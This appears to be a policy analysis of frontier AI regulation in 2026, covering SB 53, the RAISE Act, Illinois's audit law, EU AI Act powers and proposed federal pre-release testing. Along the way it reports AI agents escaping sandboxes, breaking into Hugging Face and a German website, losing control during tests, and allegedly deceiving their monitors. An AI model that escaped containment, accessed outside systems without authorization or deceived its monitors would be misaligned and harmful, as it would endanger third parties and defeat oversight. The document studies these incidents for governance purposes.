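OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 on August 21. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it was the first major AI company to request changes to the law, which it had once opposed. The company wanted developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training or evaluation. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models could not get around internal controls.

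OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident is narrow. It covers conduct that could bypass an outside party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This would include the Hugging Face hack and probably most of Anthropic's incidents, whether or not the models hid what they were doing. It would not cover someone stealing the developer's own model weights, or agents disabling the developer's monitoring without attacking anyone else. It would also not cover another incident, which OpenAI had disclosed on July 20, if the unreleased model that escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub broke no outside security controls.

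California does not appear to have changed its definition by early December 2026. OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislative session ended. In November, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that the state's remaining tasks included making sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

A spokesperson for Newsom answered criticism by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". However, the law's yearly review covers only the definitions that determine which models and companies are subject to it. The Office of Emergency Services can let companies follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead, but the Act doesn't expressly allow the office to add new kinds of incident. Broadening the definition of an incident would therefore probably require new legislation.

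Meanwhile, Attorney General Rob Bonta used other legal powers. His office opened an investigation in September and later subpoenaed OpenAI for more details about its models' security and risks, as Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. On November 16, Bonta sued the company under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, alleging that it had endangered the public and misled people about its safety practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified.

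According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. SB 53 did not necessarily require OpenAI to report the rest, since loss of control alone does not make an incident reportable. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's models tried to deceive the systems monitoring them, which is close to the wording of SB 53's deception category.

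### The Commission's questions

The European Commission first used its new enforcement powers in August, when it asked leading developers for information about security, safety and copyright, Euractiv reported. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the AI Office had then sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about their incidents, after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

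In November the Commission asked both companies for more. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, lists the subjects:

- how many incidents had occurred
- where they had affected the EU
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices
- what they knew about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor

The most revealing question is how many incidents there were. The Commission could largely have counted the serious ones itself if the companies had reported them all and it trusted the reports to be complete. It may also have wanted to know about less serious incidents, or suspected that some incidents had not been reported. In early September, Reuters reported a previously undisclosed incident from May in which OpenAI agents took over a German website.

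As of December 6, the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Formal investigations could begin that month and could lead to fines, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

### Near misses and the cost of over-reporting

The EU code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Suppose an agent escapes its sandbox and obtains a hospital's passwords, but an engineer shuts it down before it uses them. The hospital suffers no harm, but the developer has learned that its sandbox failed and that the agent would steal passwords. If the developer doesn't report this, another company with a similar sandbox may learn the same thing only from an actual attack.

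None of the rules requires developers to report every near miss. The EU code comes closest. Under it, a near miss can trigger a reassessment, and data on near misses may belong in the final report on a related serious incident. In California and New York, only the deception category could cover a near miss.

Arnold and Llerena argue for reporting more events before harm occurs. If developers have to report only mass casualties or enormous losses, officials will usually have heard of the event already. Under the current definition, a developer must also know whether an event involved deception and increased catastrophic risk, but the investigation that follows a report may be the only way to find out. They would base the duty to report on what officials could learn, which would cover events such as unexpected incidents, advanced capabilities in biology or hacking, and security failures.

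Requiring too many reports also causes problems. A company that must write a long report during an attack has fewer people free to stop it, and officials who receive thousands of minor reports may miss an important one. If a developer runs a million agent tasks a day and one in 100,000 involves an attempt to get around a restriction, reporting every attempt would mean 3,650 reports a year. California's complaint includes 80 loss-of-control incidents, and even if five other developers had as many, the state would receive only 480 reports. A duty to report only actual escapes and unauthorized access would therefore be manageable, while one covering every attempt probably would not.

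Developers may also stop looking for problems if each discovery brings bad publicity or a lawsuit. American aviation reduces this danger by separating reporting from punishment. Pilots and air traffic controllers can send confidential reports of near misses to NASA, which does not regulate them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. New York's office, by contrast, must consider sending incident reports to the attorney general, who can sue the company. This may help enforcement, but it gives companies a reason to interpret the definition of a safety incident narrowly.

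Arnold and Llerena propose several ways to limit these drawbacks. A developer could send a brief notice at first and the details after it has dealt with the emergency. It could report less urgent events periodically, with similar cases combined and names removed. Arnold and Llerena also propose minimum standards for risk assessments, so that a company could not avoid reporting by doing less testing.

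Broader reporting would also require an authority able to use the information. Ziosi and colleagues write that California must decide how to prioritize incident reports. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reports stay in an agency with little authority, companies bear the burden of reporting while the public gets little of the benefit. They suggest sharing the reports with federal and allied governments under confidentiality protections, and giving companies details of software flaws that may affect them.

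## Audits, penalties and powers to withdraw a model

Developers write the frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports that these laws require. Officials and the public need other evidence to learn whether a developer has broken its own rules or left something out. They can compare its published documents with each other, listen to its employees, read an independent audit or use legal powers to demand information. The EU can also require a developer to take a model off the market.

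### Enforcement in California and New York

California's attorney general can sue a large frontier developer that:

- fails to publish or submit a document that SB 53 requires
- makes a misleading statement that the Act prohibits
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- does not comply with its own framework

SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for them. In the text published by AGORA, the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so smaller developers face no fine under SB 53 for ignoring their lighter duties.

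The Act gives the attorney general no special power to inspect a developer's records or test its models, and it doesn't mention court orders to stop a violation. Investigators have to rely on general state powers, such as subpoenas (legal demands for evidence). The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI in September and said the office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

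A subpoena doesn't guarantee a full answer. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI replied to a subpoena with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that OpenAI has engaged "constructively" with the Attorney General's office.

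Two bodies will enforce New York's law from January 2027. The attorney general can sue large developers on the same four grounds as in California, seeking up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The new office in the Department of Financial Services can impose smaller fines itself, after a hearing. It can charge a company $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement or correct a false one, and collect any unpaid share of the office's costs.

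Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department's enforcement authority as broad, which fits its power to make rules better than its power to punish. Under the New York State Senate's text, the office's own fines concern registration and payment, so the office must rely on the attorney general to sue a company that ignores its own safety framework.

New York's Act states that it creates no private right to sue over violations, and SB 53 provides none for breaches of its safety rules. Someone harmed by a model therefore can't claim compensation under either Act just because the developer broke its framework. Both laws leave other legal claims intact, so the victim could still sue for negligence, for example, and might use the breach as evidence.

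### What the fines amount to

For a company at the $500 million threshold for large developers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue and $3 million is 0.6%. The leading developers are far bigger. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November. At that rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million in less than 11 minutes and $3 million in about half an hour.

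| Law | Maximum fine | Share of $500 million | Share of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| RAISE Act, each later violation | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.006% |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% or slightly more | 3% |

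The EU figures come from Article 101 of the AI Act. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, which is 500 times New York's highest fine for a single violation. The maximum is based on turnover in the preceding financial year, so for a fast-growing company it would be lower than current revenue suggests.

Both states considered fines ten times as high as those they adopted. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists a cut from $10 million to $1 million among the changes made in response to the bill's opponents. New York's 2026 amendment reduced the RAISE Act's maximums from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster. Even a $30 million fine would be 0.06% of $50 billion.

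The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations, which neither state's law specifies. Suppose a company releases three models and leaves four required results out of each report. If each release counts as one violation, the maximum is $3 million in California and $7 million in New York. If each missing result counts separately, California's maximum rises to $12 million, which is still about two hours of revenue for a company the size of OpenAI.

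Fines this small are unlikely to outweigh the profit from releasing a leading model early. A judgment that a company broke its safety promises might cost it more in lost customers and other lawsuits, but only if somebody discovers the violation and the attorney general sues.

### The complaints against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice publicly accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. The first accusation, in February 2026, concerned a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high" under its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. At that level, the policy called for safeguards against behavior such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without them.

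OpenAI replied that a model needed these safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company accepted that the policy's wording was ambiguous and that the company had no definitive test for such independence. It relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment.

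Outsiders can assess the wording of the policy, but they can't check OpenAI's judgment of the model without access to the tests. A court might also have to decide how far a company may interpret its own ambiguous promise in its favour. The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

The September complaint is easier to check. In May, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. In it, OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

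OpenAI said it was confident it complied with the law. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its practices meet legal requirements.

That defence is plausible if the older policy covers the same risks under different names. It is weakest for loss of control, because the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of that risk. OpenAI seems to have broken its own framework if it assigned no tiers, and even if it assigned them privately, it still had to summarise the results in its transparency reports. The Midas Project therefore has a stronger case here than in February, although no court has ruled on either complaint.

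California does not appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53 for any of these releases. Bonta's November lawsuit relies on older state laws, although its claims that OpenAI misled the public and broke its internal policies come close to what SB 53 prohibits. He may have chosen the older laws because SB 53 provides only for a fine, and he also wants a court order to stop the risky testing.

Other states have put pressure on OpenAI despite having no frontier AI law of their own. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states that demanded answers after the hack.

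### Illinois's yearly audits

Illinois is the first state to require annual compliance audits by an outside auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. Registration and whistleblower rules start in January 2027. Large frontier developers must have a framework from January 1, 2028. They must hire an auditor from that date or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later.

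The process has four steps:

1. The developer hires an independent auditor with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The law lists conflicts of interest that disqualify an auditor.
2. The auditor checks whether the developer has met its duties under the Act and whether its internal controls are good enough to ensure compliance.
3. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains each deviation and recommends improvements.
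4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the report to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

Accounts differ on whether officials receive the full audit report. Cooley says the developer sends them "the audit report", while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, appear to mean the redacted version. If officials receive only the redacted version, they could struggle to act on a deviation that the company had blacked out. Levi and colleagues say the developer must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years.

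A compliance audit checks whether a developer followed its own framework, not whether the model is safe. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a biological-weapons test before each release and to add stronger safeguards to any model that scores above 60%. The auditor can check whether staff ran the test in time, recorded the score correctly and added the safeguards when required. If a model scored 55%, the auditor could confirm that the developer had kept its promise, even if other experts thought 40% was already dangerous.

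Cooley expects AI audits to go further than that and examine judgments about model safety and whether safeguards work. A good auditor may well do so when reviewing internal controls. But the law requires the auditor to judge compliance, and a developer doesn't need a favourable report to release a model or keep it on sale. A yearly audit may also come months after the release it examines.

Even so, this kind of audit could have helped with the complaints against OpenAI, because an auditor with access to internal records could have established whether the company had assigned risk tiers and what its autonomy tests showed. A company that skips the audit faces the same fines as in New York: up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

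Illinois, like California and New York, can accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting in place of its own. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the federal standard must also require audits at least as rigorous as those in Illinois.

### California's rules for auditors

California considered mandatory audits before Illinois did. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required them from 2030. The California Assembly chose that date to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. Lawmakers removed the requirement before the bill passed, so large developers only have to disclose how they use outside assessors.

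On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations that can assess AI systems and models. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

The laws described in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) regulate people who carry out audits, according to the governor's office. They do not require a frontier developer to hire an auditor, publish an audit or pass one before releasing a model, so Fox-Sowell's phrase "new audit requirements" could mislead.

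The two laws could still make it easier to introduce an audit requirement later. One objection to an immediate requirement was that there were too few qualified auditors, and a register with common standards should make them easier to find. Developers preparing for Illinois's 2028 deadline may also look for auditors in California, though those auditors would have to meet Illinois's rules.

### Employees who report problems

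Until the Illinois audits begin, employees may be the only people who can check whether a developer keeps its promises. SB 53 protects "covered employees", those whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company.

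Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give an employee who reports a concern monthly updates on the investigation, and inform directors every quarter. California's SB 53 already contains all three requirements, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents similar rules in Illinois as an improvement on California's. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules.

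If a company punishes a covered employee for making a report, the employee can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. But an employee who wins can obtain only a court order and legal fees under these rules, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025).

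Critics object that too few people qualify for whistleblower protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility, and the Assembly committee's analysis confirms that one of them removed contractors. A contractor who tests models for a developer may know as much about a danger as an employee doing the same work.

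"Illusion" is too strong a word for the protection of ordinary employees, though, because California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law, and SB 53 expressly preserves that right. A large developer that breaks its framework violates SB 53, so an engineer outside the safety team could report it with legal protection. The gap in protection is larger when a practice is dangerous but legal, such as releasing a model under a framework with very weak thresholds.

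### The EU's ladder of powers

The European Commission can demand evidence directly from the developer of a general-purpose model and test the model itself. Its powers become more severe in stages:

1. **Information:** Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can request the documents that a provider must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance.
2. **Evaluation:** Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.
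3. **Changes:** Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties. If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can ask for measures to reduce that risk.
4. **Removal:** The same article lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict access to a model, withdraw it or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers copies or access that customers already have.

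The Commission can enforce its requests with fines, so these powers are stronger than the word "request" suggests. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently refuses a request for information, gives a misleading answer, denies access for an evaluation, ignores a request to withdraw a model or breaks the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The provider has a right to be heard first and can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

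The Commission can act before a provider admits a problem. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a model it suspects of posing a concrete risk across the EU, and companies that build products on a model can complain to the Office. If a provider offers during talks to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise legally binding.

These powers took effect on August 2, 2026, and the EU's simplification package, the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not delay them. The Commission proposed the package in November 2025, mainly to postpone rules for high-risk AI systems. According to Uuk, one of those rules, which requires an assessment of effects on fundamental rights, now applies from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2026. The proposal did not amend the articles on information requests, evaluations, withdrawals or fines for general-purpose models, but it sought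 to give the AI Office more control over AI systems that a company builds on its own model.

So far the Commission has publicly used only the lowest stage of these powers, including in its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about their security incidents. Uuk summarises an open letter in which three policy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge EU leaders to use the full range of powers if necessary. They object that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to develop its own ability to check claims about computing power and test results.

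### Withdrawal as a gate after release

A power to withdraw a model can limit the damage from a bad release. But unlike a release gate, it leaves the model on the market until officials learn of a problem, gather evidence and decide to act.

Suppose a company releases a model in the EU on March 1, and on April 10 scientists warn that it gives dangerous help with biological weapons. The Commission receives the company's documents on April 24 and finishes an evaluation on June 5. After two weeks of talks, the company withdraws the model on June 19. By then the model has been available for 110 days, 70 of them after the warning. The Act sets no fixed timetable for these steps, so a real case could move faster or much more slowly.

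A licensing authority might have stopped that model on March 1, but probably not if the dangerous ability came from a scaffold that a customer built in April. In that case, a power to withdraw the model is more useful than a licensing check it has already passed. After a withdrawal, the power may also start to work like a licensing requirement, because the developer would be unwise to sell the model again without first satisfying the Commission.

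Withdrawal does little about a model whose weights are already public, and removal from the EU market doesn't necessarily stop use in other countries.

The power also has little effect on unreleased models. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released, so the Commission had no product to take off the market. To prevent a similar attack, officials would have to change how the company conducts its tests.

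None of the three state laws lets officials withdraw a model. In Bonta's lawsuit, a court could provide a partial substitute by ordering OpenAI to stop certain tests or make them safer. But the state would have to win its case under older laws, or persuade a judge to act before the trial, while the company kept developing new models.

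## New proposals to test or block models before release

No state AI law lets officials take a model off the market, but in June 2026 the federal government used export law to make Anthropic disable its two newest models for 18 days. That year, the White House, members of both houses of Congress, OpenAI and the Future of Life Institute all proposed testing models before release or letting officials block them.

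| Mechanism | Example | Who decides | Standard | Appeal | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary government testing | Executive order of June 2 | Developer, on both testing and release | Secret cyber tests show which models qualify | Not needed, as officials can't stop a release | Signed |
| Compulsory testing without a veto | Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 | Energy Department tests, developer decides on release | Developer must take part | None reported | Not enacted |
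| Power to block release | Senate talks | Federal government | "Reasonable" steps to prevent harm | Federal court | No agreed bill when talks stalled in September |
| Power to order a shutdown | AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Emergencies such as loss of control | None reported | Introduced in July, not enacted |
| Export licence | Letter to Anthropic, June 12 | Commerce Department | None published | Very limited court review | Withdrawn June 30, but the department can reimpose it |

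### Voluntary government testing

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on June 2. It has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of how well a model can hack. A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

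Unlike the compute thresholds in the state laws, this one depends on what a model can do, so a model could cross it through post-training alone. But it covers only hacking ability, so a model that gave expert help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation partly fills this gap. It already had voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release for cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

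Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) reports that earlier drafts of the order would have given the government 90 days instead of 30. The final text states that its section on frontier models does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, calls the order voluntary in form but points to the institutions it creates, including the secret benchmarks and a review period before release. If Congress later wanted to make testing compulsory, many of the necessary institutions would already exist.

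A voluntary system can also put pressure on a company. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in late June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request and delayed the full launch. Sam Altman said publicly that the process was not quite optimal. OpenAI may have been free to refuse, but the government had just forced a competitor's models offline.

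### Compulsory testing

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences in 2023, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a Department of Energy testing programme that every developer above a compute threshold would have to join before putting its models on the market. The programme would differ from a licence because the department could not refuse a model that did badly in the tests. Officials would at least know about the danger before release, and could warn the public or use another legal power.

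In OpenAI's proposal of September 9, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked Congress for "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). An alignment evaluation tests how a model tends to behave, for example whether it deceives its developer or works around its controls, whereas most of the tests in the developers' frameworks measure what a model can do. The company also asked for common testing protocols, independent assessment, monitoring for misaligned behaviour, and prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls.

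In 2025 Altman had called government approval before release "disastrous", so this looks like a reversal. It is one if an official must agree that a model has passed, because OpenAI would then be asking for licensing. But the list of requests leaves open who would decide, and if the developer does, the gate resembles the one in the EU code.

The gate would apply before deployment, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. The requests for monitoring and written notice are therefore more relevant to that incident than the gate is.

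The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model bill by Hamza Chaudhry dated December 4, would require independent safety testing before companies use or deploy dangerous AI systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones. Because it covers use as well as deployment, it seems to apply to systems that a company uses only internally. Such a rule also has to address where testing takes place, because a test can itself be dangerous if the model escapes. The bill has no legal force until a legislature adopts it. According to the institute's summary, no federal law yet requires a risk evaluation before release.

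### A power to block unsafe models

In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would go further. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), developers would have a duty of care requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its models. The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court.

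The negotiators had published no text and disagreed about who should run the tests, and Rozen could not determine what would count as "reasonable". Even so, the plan would restore a standard of acceptable risk set by someone other than the developer, which New York's legislature deleted in March. The plan is tougher than the New York ban in one respect, because in the version that Reuters described, the government could act first and the company would have to sue. Under the New York ban, the attorney general would have had to go to court to stop a release.

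A power to block is still weaker than a licensing requirement, because companies can release a model unless officials object. The difference matters most when officials are short of staff. Suppose companies want to release 20 frontier models in a year, and the government has two teams that each need six weeks to test a model. The teams can test about 17 models. The other three would have to wait under a licensing system, but companies could release them untested if the government only had a power to block.

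By September 29, the talks had stalled. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the November election and the new Congress in January (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Any bill not passed before the new Congress begins will lapse. A bill would also need the president's signature, and on September 14 Trump said existing powers over technology companies were adequate.

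### A power to order a shutdown

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to report incidents and build the technical means to shut down, throttle or suspend those models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). In certain emergencies, including a loss of control, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps. Lieu's office explains that the department would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

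The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the same department, would determine much of the bill's scope by writing rules on which companies, models and incidents it covers. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) puts the fines at up to $2 million a day for having no working switch and up to $20 million a day for disobeying a shutdown order. The maximum $20 million fine would be about 15% of OpenAI's daily revenue of roughly $137 million.

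A shutdown order, like the EU's power to withdraw a model, comes only after the danger has appeared. But depending on the agency's rules, it could also cover an unreleased model. An order would have come too late for Hugging Face, which had stopped the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible.

### The export order against Anthropic

The only measure that stopped a model in 2026 was an export control. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 to trusted partners. Three days later, it received a government letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).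 Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, calls the order the first export control to target specific AI models.

US export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner within the country as a "deemed export", which is why the order could apply to Anthropic's own staff. The licence requirement covered only foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone, including Americans.

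The department did not publish the letter or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. The act lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often used such letters for sales of chips to China, but never so broadly. The act also exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of federal agencies, which leaves a company few claims other than constitutional ones.

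According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the method involved asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws, and that the results were minor and achievable with other public models. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. The government had not published its evidence, so outsiders could not tell which side was right.

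On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the department had withdrawn the controls and that exports of the two models no longer needed a licence, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. In return, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change, Sobhan reports. Anthropic accepted lifecycle duties, but under a private arrangement that applies to one developer, with a renewed licence requirement as the penalty for failing to meet them.

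All this happened within a month of an executive order that disclaimed mandatory licensing. The disclaimer covers only the order's section on frontier models, and the order leaves other legal powers intact, so there is no legal contradiction. In practice, though, a developer could not rely on the disclaimer as assurance that the government would let it release a model.

### The House drafts and the state laws

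Some of these plans would leave the disclosure duties in California, New York and Illinois in place. The June executive order does not mention state law, and accounts of the AI Kill Switch Act do not mention any override of it. According to Rozen, the Senate plan would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models. Without a text, it is unclear how much of SB 53 or the RAISE Act would remain in force.

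The two House drafts on transparency are more specific. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Its frontier rules closely follow SB 53. They require published frameworks and use the same revenue threshold for large developers and the same casualty and damage figures for catastrophic risk. The fines are much larger, at up to $1 million a day, so a 90-day violation could cost $90 million, compared with $1 million in California if a court counted it as a single violation.

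In exchange, the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. The three states' frontier laws would be "federalized", and state attorneys general would enforce the national standards, according to a document from Trahan's office described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also bar states from requiring tests before release, Insurance Journal (2026) reports. States therefore could not set stricter conditions for release, while the draft's own frontier rules mostly require disclosure and risk management.

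Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the override would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but says the override makes it do more harm than good as written. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some conservatives also opposed the override, including Representative Chip Roy, who called it a "non-starter".

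In July, Obernolte introduced a shorter bill, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which narrows the override and adds an emergency power. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive registrations and incident reports and set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks. SB 53 sets no such requirements. The Under Secretary would also license independent verification organizations to act as auditors, but developers would not need a licence for their models.

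The bill's definition of a critical safety incident is also broader than the states' definitions. According to a summary by Lori Trahan's office (2026), it includes theft of model weights and loss of control, even if no one is hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack under this definition. The FRONTIER Act would override some state rules but give officials more information than those rules do now.

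### Arguments over official approval

Supporters of approval before release still rely on two premises from 2023, that penalties come too late for some harms and that self-regulation gives too little protection. They doubt that developers can judge their own models fairly, since a company that delays a release may lose customers to one that doesn't. The incidents of 2026 strengthened this argument because they took place at leading companies that had already published safety frameworks.

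The Future of Life Institute recommended in 2024 that developers of the most advanced systems have to prove that a model is suitable for release, and that independent auditors have the authority to block a release. Placing the burden of proof on developers means that a model is held back when its test results are inconclusive. The same model could be released if officials had to show that it was dangerous.

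The export order itself also provides an argument for a statute. Just Security warns that unless the government considers wider safety rules, the Commerce Department may be left with only one-off private directives. Anthropic protested against the order, but said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent, fair and technically grounded statutory process. On this view, officials will stop some releases whatever Congress does, and with a statute companies would at least know what the test is and how to appeal.

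Delay is the most obvious drawback. If a company releases a model every three months, a 90-day review would take up all the time between releases, and a 30-day review would take up a third of it. Waiting can also harm security, because defenders use the same abilities as attackers to find and fix software flaws. These objections apply more strongly to a slow licence than to a power to block, which officials would use only against some models.

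Large companies can afford approval more easily than small ones. Stanciuc raises this concern about OpenAI's list of requests, noting that a company that asks for regulation usually wants a particular kind. If testing a model costs $5 million, a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue would spend 0.01% of it, while one with $50 million would spend 10%. A revenue threshold like those in state laws would exempt small companies, including any with a dangerous model. Government-funded testing would avoid that trade-off, but taxpayers would pay for it.

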